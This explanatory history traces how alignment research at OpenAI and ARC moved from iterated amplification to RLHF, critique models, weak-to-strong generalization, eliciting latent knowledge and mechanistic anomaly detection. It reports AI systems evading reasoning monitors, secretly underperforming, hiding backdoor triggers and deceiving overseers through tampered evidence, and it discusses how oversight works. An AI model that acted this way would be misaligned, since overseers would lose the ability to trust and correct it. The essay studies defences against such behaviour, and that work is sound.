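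However, human judgments from the upper levels, where amplification should matter most, added no measurable improvement. The model seems to have learned to summarize from the easier tasks and then applied the same skill further up. This is encouraging evidence that models generalize well, but it is little evidence about supervising hard tasks. Summarizing is also unusually easy to split because every part is the same kind of task as the whole, which isn't true of designing a transit system. Much of the need for a tree of tasks also came from the model's short context window, a limit that later models would not share.

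I think the experiment was a good reason to run a second one, but not to make amplification the centre of OpenAI's alignment work.

### InstructGPT

Six months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported a much broader use of plain RLHF. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow the kinds of instructions that customers gave it, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, four to nine at a time. Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking nine answers yields 36 of them.

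RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by adding the term γ E[log π(*x*)] to the objective, where *x* is now a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data. The term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where answers were supposed to use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and gave several possible reasons. Training the largest model this way took less than 2% of the computation used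 to train GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were improving existing AI systems instead of thinking abstractly about ones that didn't exist yet. They considered clear evidence of what works essential, and admitted that their approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They still called RLHF an "important building block" for proposals such as amplification and debate, and gave the book experiment as an example. But they also cited the amplification paper when they wrote that alignment research had tended to be abstract or confined to small artificial problems.

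The InstructGPT research did not test whether RLHF works when people can't judge the output. More than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and the researchers generally told labellers to skip evaluations that required expertise they didn't have.

None of these papers explains why OpenAI didn't follow the book experiment with a larger test of amplification. The closest thing to an explanation is Ouyang and colleagues' preference for methods they could test on current systems. RLHF had a large advantage by that standard because it had already improved a product. Another book experiment would have needed a new way to train the upper levels, and labellers would have had to read more novels to find out whether it worked.

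## Did critique models and weak-to-strong generalization replace amplification at OpenAI?

In practice, critique models and weak-to-strong generalization did replace amplification at OpenAI. Both address the same problem as amplification. A critique model gives a human judge an AI assistant, as amplification does, but provides only one layer of assistance. Weak-to-strong generalization gives the judge no help and relies on a strong model to do better than the flawed labels it learns from. OpenAI still named amplification in its 2022 alignment plan, and its researchers described critics as the first step of a recursive method, but neither of its two main papers on critics went beyond that step.

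### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in short summaries that answered questions about a passage. Saunders had worked on Ought's experiments, and his co-authors Wu and Ouyang had led the book experiment. In one passage, the narrator admires a king called Steve who does all the work himself. The summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and a helpful critique was that the story is set in a video game.

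Labellers had to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. Labellers working alone criticized 54% of model-written summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while those with help criticized 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

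Labellers might have produced longer lists only because they accepted bad suggestions. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The summary writers considered about the same share of critiques valid in both cases, 73% without help and 71% with it.

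This is good evidence that a critic can help people, although the task was one where they needed little help. Labellers took at most about ten minutes per summary, and the biggest increase was in the number of minor flaws they found. The model's critiques were also less helpful on average than human ones.

A second, less encouraging finding came from comparing critiques with another skill the same models had learned, estimating whether a summary contained any flaw without saying what it was. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and used each skill to choose between them. Choosing by estimate gave better summaries than choosing by critique, and this gap didn't shrink as models got larger. Results on artificial tasks were mixed, with critiques doing better on addition and reading comprehension. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't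 put into words.

Part of the gap may arise simply because a model can recognize the writing style of a labeller who makes more mistakes, in which case it has no particular flaw to report. But a critic can only help with problems it can explain. Christiano had found the same limit in amplification, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not address it.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a critic model from the GPT-4 family, on code that ChatGPT had written. One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass.

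Training a code critic on human preferences is hard because people may not know whether an obscure complaint is right. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs had been inserted. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

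CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs ChatGPT had made itself. By a rough extrapolation, a model with ChatGPT's ordinary training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to catch as many inserted bugs.

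But a critic that makes more complaints finds more real bugs and also invents more. CriticGPT's developers controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *m* × number of comments.

If *m* is 0.3, the search chooses a critique with one more comment if its score is less than 0.3 lower. A higher *m* produces longer critiques that catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Labellers reward bad code when a bug goes unnoticed, and they may mark down good code when a critique invents one.

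Having contractors edit CriticGPT's comments improved the balance between completeness and false or trivial complaints. They often deleted some of the comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. Contractors working alone still made the fewest false complaints.

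The critic also worked on tasks other than code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", and asked people to recheck those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second labeller rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first group saw only answers that the critic had singled out, but picking out suspicious answers is itself useful.

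McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on assisted judgments writes better code, because it would have been too expensive. They assumed that it would, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. Amplification depends on this untested step, since training on the improved judgments has to produce a better model for the next round.

### One layer of assistance

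In amplification, a person checking whether some code was safe could ask separate questions about file access, passwords and network connections. With a critic, the person always asks "What is wrong with this answer?" and has to judge the reply without further help.

To make this recursive, people would train a first critic by themselves, then use it to help them train a second critic on harder material, and so on. Saunders and colleagues suggested this as future work and called the result "critiquers of critiquers". McAleese and colleagues wrote that critique was only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and that they did not know when a further step would be appropriate or whether critiques would work for it.

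Stopping at one layer means nobody has to find a good way to split the task, and mistakes can't build up from level to level as they did in the book summaries. But people can use only criticisms that they can check themselves, and a critic doesn't help with an obfuscated argument if it can't find the false step.

### The 2022 plan and Superalignment

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out a three-part plan to train AI using human feedback, train AI to help people evaluate, and train AI to do alignment research. For the second part, OpenAI named recursive reward modeling, debate and amplification, but said its main direction was based on recursive reward modeling. Leike, one of the plan's authors, had worked on recursive reward modeling at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in early 2021, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023).

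The plan also used the book experiment as an example of this direction, because chapter summaries can help someone judge a summary of the whole book. Wu and colleagues had called the same experiment a form of amplification, and both labels fit because the two methods are closely related. So in 2022 OpenAI had settled on one of the amplification family of methods rather than rejecting them all.

The third part did more to reduce the need for amplification. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find. It aimed instead to align a system just capable enough to do alignment research better than people, and have that system work on the remaining alignment problems. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called this "a more modest goal".

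Such a system might need only a little recursion. Leike later guessed that his team had to align models with up to four orders of magnitude more pretraining compute than human-level models. He thought this might correspond to two or three steps of recursive reward modeling, whereas people who discussed amplification had imagined ten rounds, or even a hundred.

The plan's weakness, which OpenAI acknowledged, is that a model good enough to help with alignment might already be dangerous. Critics also pointed out that the plan could speed up AI research in general. Leike accepted that the automation of machine learning research might already be under way by the time such a model contributed much to alignment.

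In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over the same period. The team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. To train it, OpenAI would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would also add a new element to the plan by studying how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't.

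### Weak-to-strong generalization

That December, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tested what happens when a strong model learns from a supervisor that is much worse at the task. The experiments used a small model as the supervisor because nobody could yet test this with people supervising superhuman AI.

1. A small model trains on correct answers, then labels new examples, with mistakes.
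2. A large model trains on those labels.
3. For comparison, another copy of the large model trains on correct answers.

The large model could simply learn to copy the small one, mistakes included. The hope is that it already understands the task from pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. To measure success, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered as

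PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong accuracy − weak accuracy).

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A newer vision model reached 74.9% after training on correct labels and 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels, so it recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42% of the gap. Another student recovered 58% of its gap but was right only 60.7% of the time, because it would have reached just 63.7% with correct labels. PGR measures how much of its potential improvement over the supervisor each student achieves, so a student with a higher PGR can be less accurate.

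The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even for the widest gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
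| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Using models of intermediate size as stepping stones |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | First training on the text of the conversations added about 10 to 20 points |

The confidence method rewards the student for keeping its own answer even when that answer differs from the label. GPT-4 trained this way with a supervisor at about GPT-2's level came close to GPT-3.5's level on the language questions.

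The chain of models used in chess is the closest thing here to iterated amplification. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. But no model gets help with its labels, so the method has a sequence of overseers without the amplification. The method made little difference on the language questions and none on human preferences.

Predicting preferences is the most relevant of the three tasks, because RLHF needs a model that does this. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They were encouraged that student models almost always outperformed their supervisors and that simple changes sometimes helped a great deal, but no method worked on all three tasks.

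Amplification and weak-to-strong generalization differ in when they are meant to improve on human judgment. Suppose a person can judge 60% of some hard answers correctly. With amplification, researchers try to raise that to, say, 80% before training a model on the judgments. With weak-to-strong generalization, they train on the 60% judgments and hope the model reaches 80% by itself. Nobody has to split the task or explain the answer, so the second method might reach the knowledge that Christiano feared no assistant could explain. But if the model reaches only 65%, people may have no way to tell.

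### Would it work with human supervisors?

Burns and colleagues listed two main ways in which their experiments might be easier than the real problem. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so a model trained on human judgments could learn to reproduce them, including the errors. The models in the experiments were not very good at imitating weaker models, and larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

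The researchers tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" This made the supervisors easy to imitate, and students recovered on average only 0.2% of the gap, down from about 20%. With the confidence method, the figure fell from about 80% to under 5%. I find this the most worrying result in the paper because it suggests that much of the success depended on students not being able to easily predict their supervisors' mistakes.

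The kind of mistake a supervisor makes matters as well as the number. A student can learn to ignore random labeling errors because they form no pattern, but if the supervisor always mislabels the longest questions, the student can learn to do the same. People's mistakes are often systematic. In Ought's film-review experiment, for instance, the same misleading quotations fooled several judges.

The second difference is that the GPT-4 models had probably read human discussions of many of the test tasks. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out. The image experiment partly addresses this, because its students had learned from unlabelled pictures and still beat AlexNet. Burns and colleagues also assumed that a pretrained model would not already be deceptive, and did not test whether the preference models would stay accurate once another model was trained to score well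 on them.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that the method's main limits come from the quality of the supervisor and from students that fit the supervisor's labels too closely. It also proved that, under certain assumptions, a student predicting numerical values beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. If supervisor quality limits the result, better supervision is still worth having, and methods such as amplification could provide it.

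The experiment is cheap to repeat because it needs no human labellers. Burns, Leike and colleagues released their code and announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI. But the field stayed small. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers worked on it.

### Leike's case for combining the two

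In a companion post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike argued that either approach would be enough if it worked perfectly, but he expected to need both. For example, an AI critic could help people compare answers more accurately, and a strong model could then generalize from those comparisons to cases where the critic couldn't help.

One of his combinations is close to amplification. A model repeatedly splits a task until it can't split the pieces further, and a reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods supervises the pieces. This would remove amplification's requirement that the smallest pieces be easy enough for a person to judge reliably.

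Leike was wary of relying on generalization alone, which he called a "leap of faith". He thought a superhuman model would probably know when people couldn't check its work, and that this would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. He preferred to use generalization where its failure would do less harm, such as in checking a model that people had trained in another way. He also suggested testing for lies by splitting up a task, as amplification does, and checking whether the model's answer to the whole task agrees with its answers to the parts.

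### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. The remaining members, about 25 people, moved to other groups. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power. Managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and that there had never been a clear way to calculate the 20%.

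Leike's public complaints were about priorities and resources, and he didn't say that the research had failed. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI described disbanding its long-term safety team as integrating the work more deeply into its research teams (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, said they wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones.

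The CriticGPT paper came out that summer, after OpenAI had disbanded the team that wrote it. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over Leike's role, had left by late August. Burns, Wu and several other researchers from the two lines of work had also left by then, according to Fortune (2024).

### How OpenAI supervises its models now

OpenAI now uses AI to supervise AI on a much larger scale than in 2022, but mostly to catch bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three methods: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors models inside the company. Simple detectors read a model's internal activity, a second model reviews its behaviour, and other AI systems investigate before people respond.

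These layers look a little like recursive oversight, since several AI systems help a person judge another, but their main purpose is to let people step in before an incident gets worse. Amplification uses such help to train the next model, which then helps supervise its successor. OpenAI also has a reason not to reward models directly for what monitors detect in their written reasoning, because the models could learn to hide their intentions. OpenAI publishes little about how it trains its reward models, so assisted judgments may still play a part there, but its recent accounts of testing and monitoring don't describe a chain of overseers in which each helps train the next.

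The idea behind critique models has lasted better. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find and diagnose unexpected misbehaviour from users' responses. The aim is to find problems that no tester had thought of. Tests before release miss some problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

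OpenAI also relies heavily on good behaviour generalizing to situations it hasn't tested, though people no longer have to be the weak supervisors. Transformer reported that in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI called the model's underlying alignment the "main lever" for avoiding harm, and monitoring of its reasoning an additional layer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in every setting.

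That reliance matters more as monitoring becomes harder. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to try. Astra still broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also wrote that it would probably be unable to catch Astra secretly underperforming on purpose.

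## Why did Christiano leave OpenAI's applied work and take up eliciting latent knowledge?

In 2021 Christiano stopped doing applied work at OpenAI, went back to theory, and chose a problem that amplification had left unsolved. By his own account, he had thought amplification was incomplete since early 2018, so no new doubt about it prompted his return to theory. Those older doubts do explain his choice of problem. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit he founded that year, he looked for a way to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer, even with help from AI assistants.

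### What Christiano thought, and when

The best record of Christiano's reasons is an exchange in the comments on *My research methodology*. Shah remembered people saying around 2016 that amplification would struggle to translate between languages if each worker knew only one of them. He asked why this objection had since become serious enough for Christiano to look for a different algorithm.

Christiano also dated the translation example to about 2016. At the time he thought the learning itself might happen inside amplification's tree, with some workers studying one half of the data, others studying the other half, and both passing summaries upward. But the trained model could neither memorize those summaries nor reproduce them when it answered a question. His later example of the AI that learns physics from videos has the same problem.

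Until mid-2017, Christiano still thought that something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed "more fundamental extra ingredients", and he was discussing this at OpenAI, mostly with Irving. So he had believed for months that the method was missing something important when the amplification paper, on which he was first author, came out in October 2018. Ought's group experiments only began that autumn, so their results can't have caused his doubts.

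Christiano's public writing lagged behind his thinking. Wei Dai asked how he could write in 2020 that he had not become more pessimistic about amplification, then publish a different algorithm a month later. Christiano answered that the 2020 post covered the same kinds of hard cases as one he had written a year and a half earlier, and that he was largely catching up in public with his recent posts. He thought his views had stopped changing so quickly largely because applied work had taken up much of his time since 2016. He also said that the problem of arguments too long to check should have been obvious before Barnes's experiments, but that so many things might have been broken that he could not give each one enough attention.

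Christiano denied that he had once had a finished algorithm and then abandoned it. He was perhaps most optimistic halfway through writing up an early version, and by the end of that post he had already thought of a way it could fail. He saw no clear line between making big changes to amplification and replacing it.

### Leaving OpenAI

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, and Leike took over his role. Christiano announced ARC in April and was its only staff member at first. He thought there was a good chance of big improvements in alignment within a few years, and hoped leading laboratories would adopt them. Later that year he told Filan that he had spent years mostly writing code and now stared at whiteboards.

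Christiano wrote that he had put theory aside to help get applied work going and was now returning to it "for a variety of reasons", but definitely not because he had come to believe that the algorithms weren't ready. Yet the post he was commenting on uses amplification as an example of a method with a plausible story of failure. It also describes imitative generalization, his proposed fix, as a response to amplification's "big remaining limitation".

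Both statements can be true, because the denial is about the kind of work he did and the post is about which problem to work on. If doubts about the algorithm had been enough to send him back to theory, he would probably have gone in 2018. He also thought that if he had stayed in applied work, he might still have moved on to yet another algorithm, but more slowly. He didn't list his reasons for leaving in that exchange, so the timing of his departure in January 2021 remains partly unexplained.

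Christiano still believed in applied research. He thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if theory produced a good algorithm, he expected the applied work on it to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work. He knew plenty of people who thought he had been wrong to move into applied work in 2016 and would be wrong to leave it.

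### A different standard of success

At ARC, Christiano would propose a way of training an AI, then look for a plausible story in which the training produces a system that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. He treated a story as plausible until something showed that it wasn't. If he found such a story, he revised the proposal or tried another. If he didn't, he filled in more details, which usually makes a failure easier to find. A proposal that survived this process would be ready for someone to build and test.

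This is a much higher bar than Irving's standard, which Christiano described as being good enough in practice. Christiano feared that a method suited to human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. He could also examine many proposals on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he couldn't tell such a story. Failure could also be useful if it produced a simple case where misalignment seemed unavoidable. He was hopeful because he thought researchers in theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't.

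Many others thought this far too optimistic. Christiano told Filan that critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and those in machine learning laboratories disagreed about much else, but both groups expected him to spend years getting nowhere and then give up. Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography hadn't discouraged him, since systems with security proofs have turned out to be vulnerable. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe the attacks a proof leaves out, and that the people who build the systems often don't make security a priority. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he studied cases where the analysis had gone subtly wrong.

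Another commenter worried that solutions for toy problems would fail on real ones. Christiano answered that a method that can't handle simple kinds of reasoning probably can't handle complicated ones either. That is a good reason to discard methods that fail on toy problems, but a weaker reason to trust those that pass. He planned to move on to harder cases once he had solved the simple ones.

### The diamond in the vault

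In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), Christiano and colleagues applied this method to an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The AI that operates the vault includes a predictor, which takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A second model learns how people would judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions it predicts they would rate highest. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks perfect.

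To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that this would happen. The researchers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The difficulty is training the reporter to answer honestly.

The simplest approach is to train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator translates the predictor's internal account of events into human terms. The human simulator looks at the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them. They disagree only when the evidence would fool a person, and people can't label those cases correctly.

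Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 examples, a perfect translator matches 99.8% of the labels, while a simulator that copies the mistakes can match all of them. Christiano and colleagues mostly assumed perfect labels because the problem remains even without mistakes. OpenAI later found some evidence that the worry is realistic in a weak-to-strong test with easily imitated supervisors.

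### Why AI assistants were not enough

Christiano and colleagues first tried to get better labels by having one person operate the vault and try to fool another. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one that the observer doesn't think of, so the observer sees nothing wrong. If the operator provides the label, a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer. But a reporter could score perfectly by checking for all 100 weaknesses, and it would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human knows.

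The next step was to give the operator AI assistants trained by amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling. The report assumed for the sake of argument that these methods worked and that the assistants honestly explained what they found. The operator could then carry out and label attacks that no unaided person would understand.

The counterexample starts from the possibility that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce their errors, may find useful knowledge with much less computation than any process that people can follow. For instance, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold might take far less computation than training a system that can explain why each protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues wanted a competitive solution, one that used only slightly more computation than ordinary training. Within that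 limit, the vault's AI might learn things that the assistants never discover. A reporter that simulates a person with those assistants would then pass every test but miss the attack that matters.

Christiano gave Filan a simpler example. Training can store the height of the Eiffel Tower in a model's weights, but nobody can work out the height by splitting the question into smaller ones. People could find it by dividing up the training data and reading it, but amplification would need copies of the trained model to do that, and they may not be able to.

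The argument depends on the claim about efficiency, which the report didn't test with experiments. Christiano and his colleagues called the claim plausible and acknowledged that somebody might refute it by showing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on assistants in every possible case, but it doesn't show how much they could help in practice. Christiano and his colleagues also recognized that some people hoped to avoid the problem by aligning only weaker systems, which would then help to solve it. OpenAI adopted roughly that plan the following year.

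ARC still had a use for amplification. Its report sketched a larger plan in which a person with amplified abilities judges possible futures, and developers distill those judgments into a reward model for training a safe AI. Solving ELK would let the person ask basic questions about those futures, such as whether the people in them are really alive. ARC thought this step contained much of the plan's difficulty.

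### Rewarding honesty directly

Better labels alone could not separate the two reporters, and the report found that imitative generalization didn't solve the problem either. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for features of the reporter's calculations that training could penalize. ARC also offered prizes for new ideas. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) explained that ARC could describe a failure for every strategy it had considered, though such failures "may or may not come up in practice". The last idea in the table comes from ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022), and the others are from the report.

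| What training would discourage | Why this might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated reporters | A translator needs to locate only a few human concepts, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor's view of the world may be so large and unfamiliar that translating it is harder than simulating a person |
| Slow reporters | A translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | With ten trillion variables to search, looking up an answer may take longer than simulating a person |
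| Reporters that wait for the final footage | The predictor works out that a theft has happened before it works out what the camera will show | Once a thief has disabled the camera, a reporter can say "safe" because nobody will notice a theft, before knowing whether there will be one |
| Reporters whose answers vary too little | A translator can give different answers about two situations that look the same on camera | A dishonest reporter can choose at random among stories that fit the footage |

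The first two failures arise only when the predictor is very large, and Christiano and colleagues thought that a well-chosen set of training questions might still make honesty the faster strategy. They were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. He told Filan that he might know by the end of 2022 whether the theoretical work was making progress, and could wind it down if it wasn't.

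### From honest answers to explanations

By the end of 2022 ARC had no worst-case solution, but it had found another approach, which was to detect when something looks normal for an unusual reason. The ELK report had already suggested this idea with the example of a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. Normally it looks the same because nothing has happened to it, but it would also look the same if someone had swapped it for an identical chair. The overseer doesn't need to understand how the swap happened, only that the usual reason no longer applies.

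ARC developed this into mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would explain why the camera shows a diamond during training, and a detector would raise an alarm whenever the camera showed one for a different reason. They would not have to train a reporter to translate the predictor's internal representations.

This requires explanations that a computer can use, and a full mathematical proof about a large network is usually infeasible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore studied heuristic arguments, which estimate a result by treating parts of a calculation as independent until someone points out a connection between them. New information can overturn such an estimate, but not a valid proof. ARC said it was trying to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers.

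ARC also took up more immediate work, with Barnes leading a project that tested whether language models could carry out dangerous tasks on their own. The project separated from ARC in late 2023 and became METR, which now evaluates models from the leading laboratories. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, while ARC's other researchers continued the theoretical work.

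### Predicting rare disasters

Part of that work concerned failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests may never include the trigger, but the failure could become common once the model is in use. Hilton argued that examining a model's internals was more promising than only watching its outputs. The experiments he described used language models with just one to four layers.

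Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how much analyzing a network could help in estimating the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose a disaster happens only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the analysis shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million tests, whereas finding one disaster by random testing would take about 10¹⁸.

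In 2025 ARC organized its research around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Let *M* be a network that produces a number, and suppose that someone wants to know its average output. Running *M* on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the outputs. According to a first version of the principle, every network has an explanation π, of about the same length as its list of weights or shorter, from which an estimator *G* can do at least as well in about the same time:

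(*G*(π) − E[*M*])² ≤ ε² Var[*M*].

If *M* answers yes half the time and ε is 0.01, *G* has the time needed for 10,000 runs and must typically get within half a percentage point. In this version π could just contain the answer, so the full version requires *G* to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network from one explanation. *G* may run *M* on particular inputs, but it needs a structural reason to assume that other inputs give similar results. ARC calls this being "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of it.

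For example, a circuit might take 100 bits as input and output 1 for 49% of inputs, while a simple estimate gives 50%. Random sampling takes about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If π shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, *G* can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

ARC reported algorithms that match sampling on several random mathematical problems, including estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true. It had also made progress on random networks and trained two-layer networks. All of these are much simpler than a modern language model. A practically useful version of the principle also requires finding the explanation in roughly the time it takes to train the network. Finding it would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considered a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

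By this point the research looked very different from amplification, which depends on people understanding every small step. ARC's explanations could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only an algorithm would have to use them.

The 2025 agenda still needs a way to recognize a bad outcome. ARC's illustrative plan trains a model against a catastrophe detector, which might be a team of AI systems that carefully investigate the model's behaviour. A good estimator could predict how often the detector would raise an alarm, but not whether the detector was right. ARC acknowledged that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. It believed its research could eventually solve this problem too, but mostly set it aside. Amplification was meant to solve a very similar problem by making the overseer more capable.

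### Christiano's return

Christiano came back to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This could happen, for example, if people can't recognize malicious behaviour even when an untrusted AI adviser points it out. He considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan.

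Christiano described the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained the surprising patterns they find, but nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it will solve a set of maths problems. Christiano thought this was only because the model is so complex, and that an explanation very likely exists. The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so gradient descent could do both. He rated its chances at less than 50-50.

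Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thought its work over the next few years might reduce the risk from AI by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also wrote that most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, which he had underrated in 2016.

If the bets fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance he will find out within 6 to 12 months. He set himself a similar test in 2021, but by the end of 2022 ARC had neither solved ELK nor given up on theory. The new test should be easier to judge, because researchers can measure whether an explanation predicts a network's behaviour as well as sampling does.

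## Did better models, money or staff changes drive the moves?

Models, money and staff each explain part of the moves. Weak language models held amplification back, but GPT-3 arrived too late to be the reason Ought stopped its experiments. No public evidence suggests that Ought's donors pushed it to change. OpenAI's first product gave human feedback a commercial use, but OpenAI had already been working on human feedback for about three years. The most important staff change was probably at OpenAI, where amplification's main developer left and a researcher who preferred a different method took over.

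| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind publish their first joint work on human feedback |
| 2019 | OpenAI applies human feedback to GPT-2, and Ought tries GPT-2 on splitting questions |
| End of 2019 | Ought ends its experiments with human participants |
| May and June 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3, then its first commercial product |
| Late 2020 | Ought introduces Elicit |
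| December 2020 | OpenAI announces that Dario Amodei is leaving |
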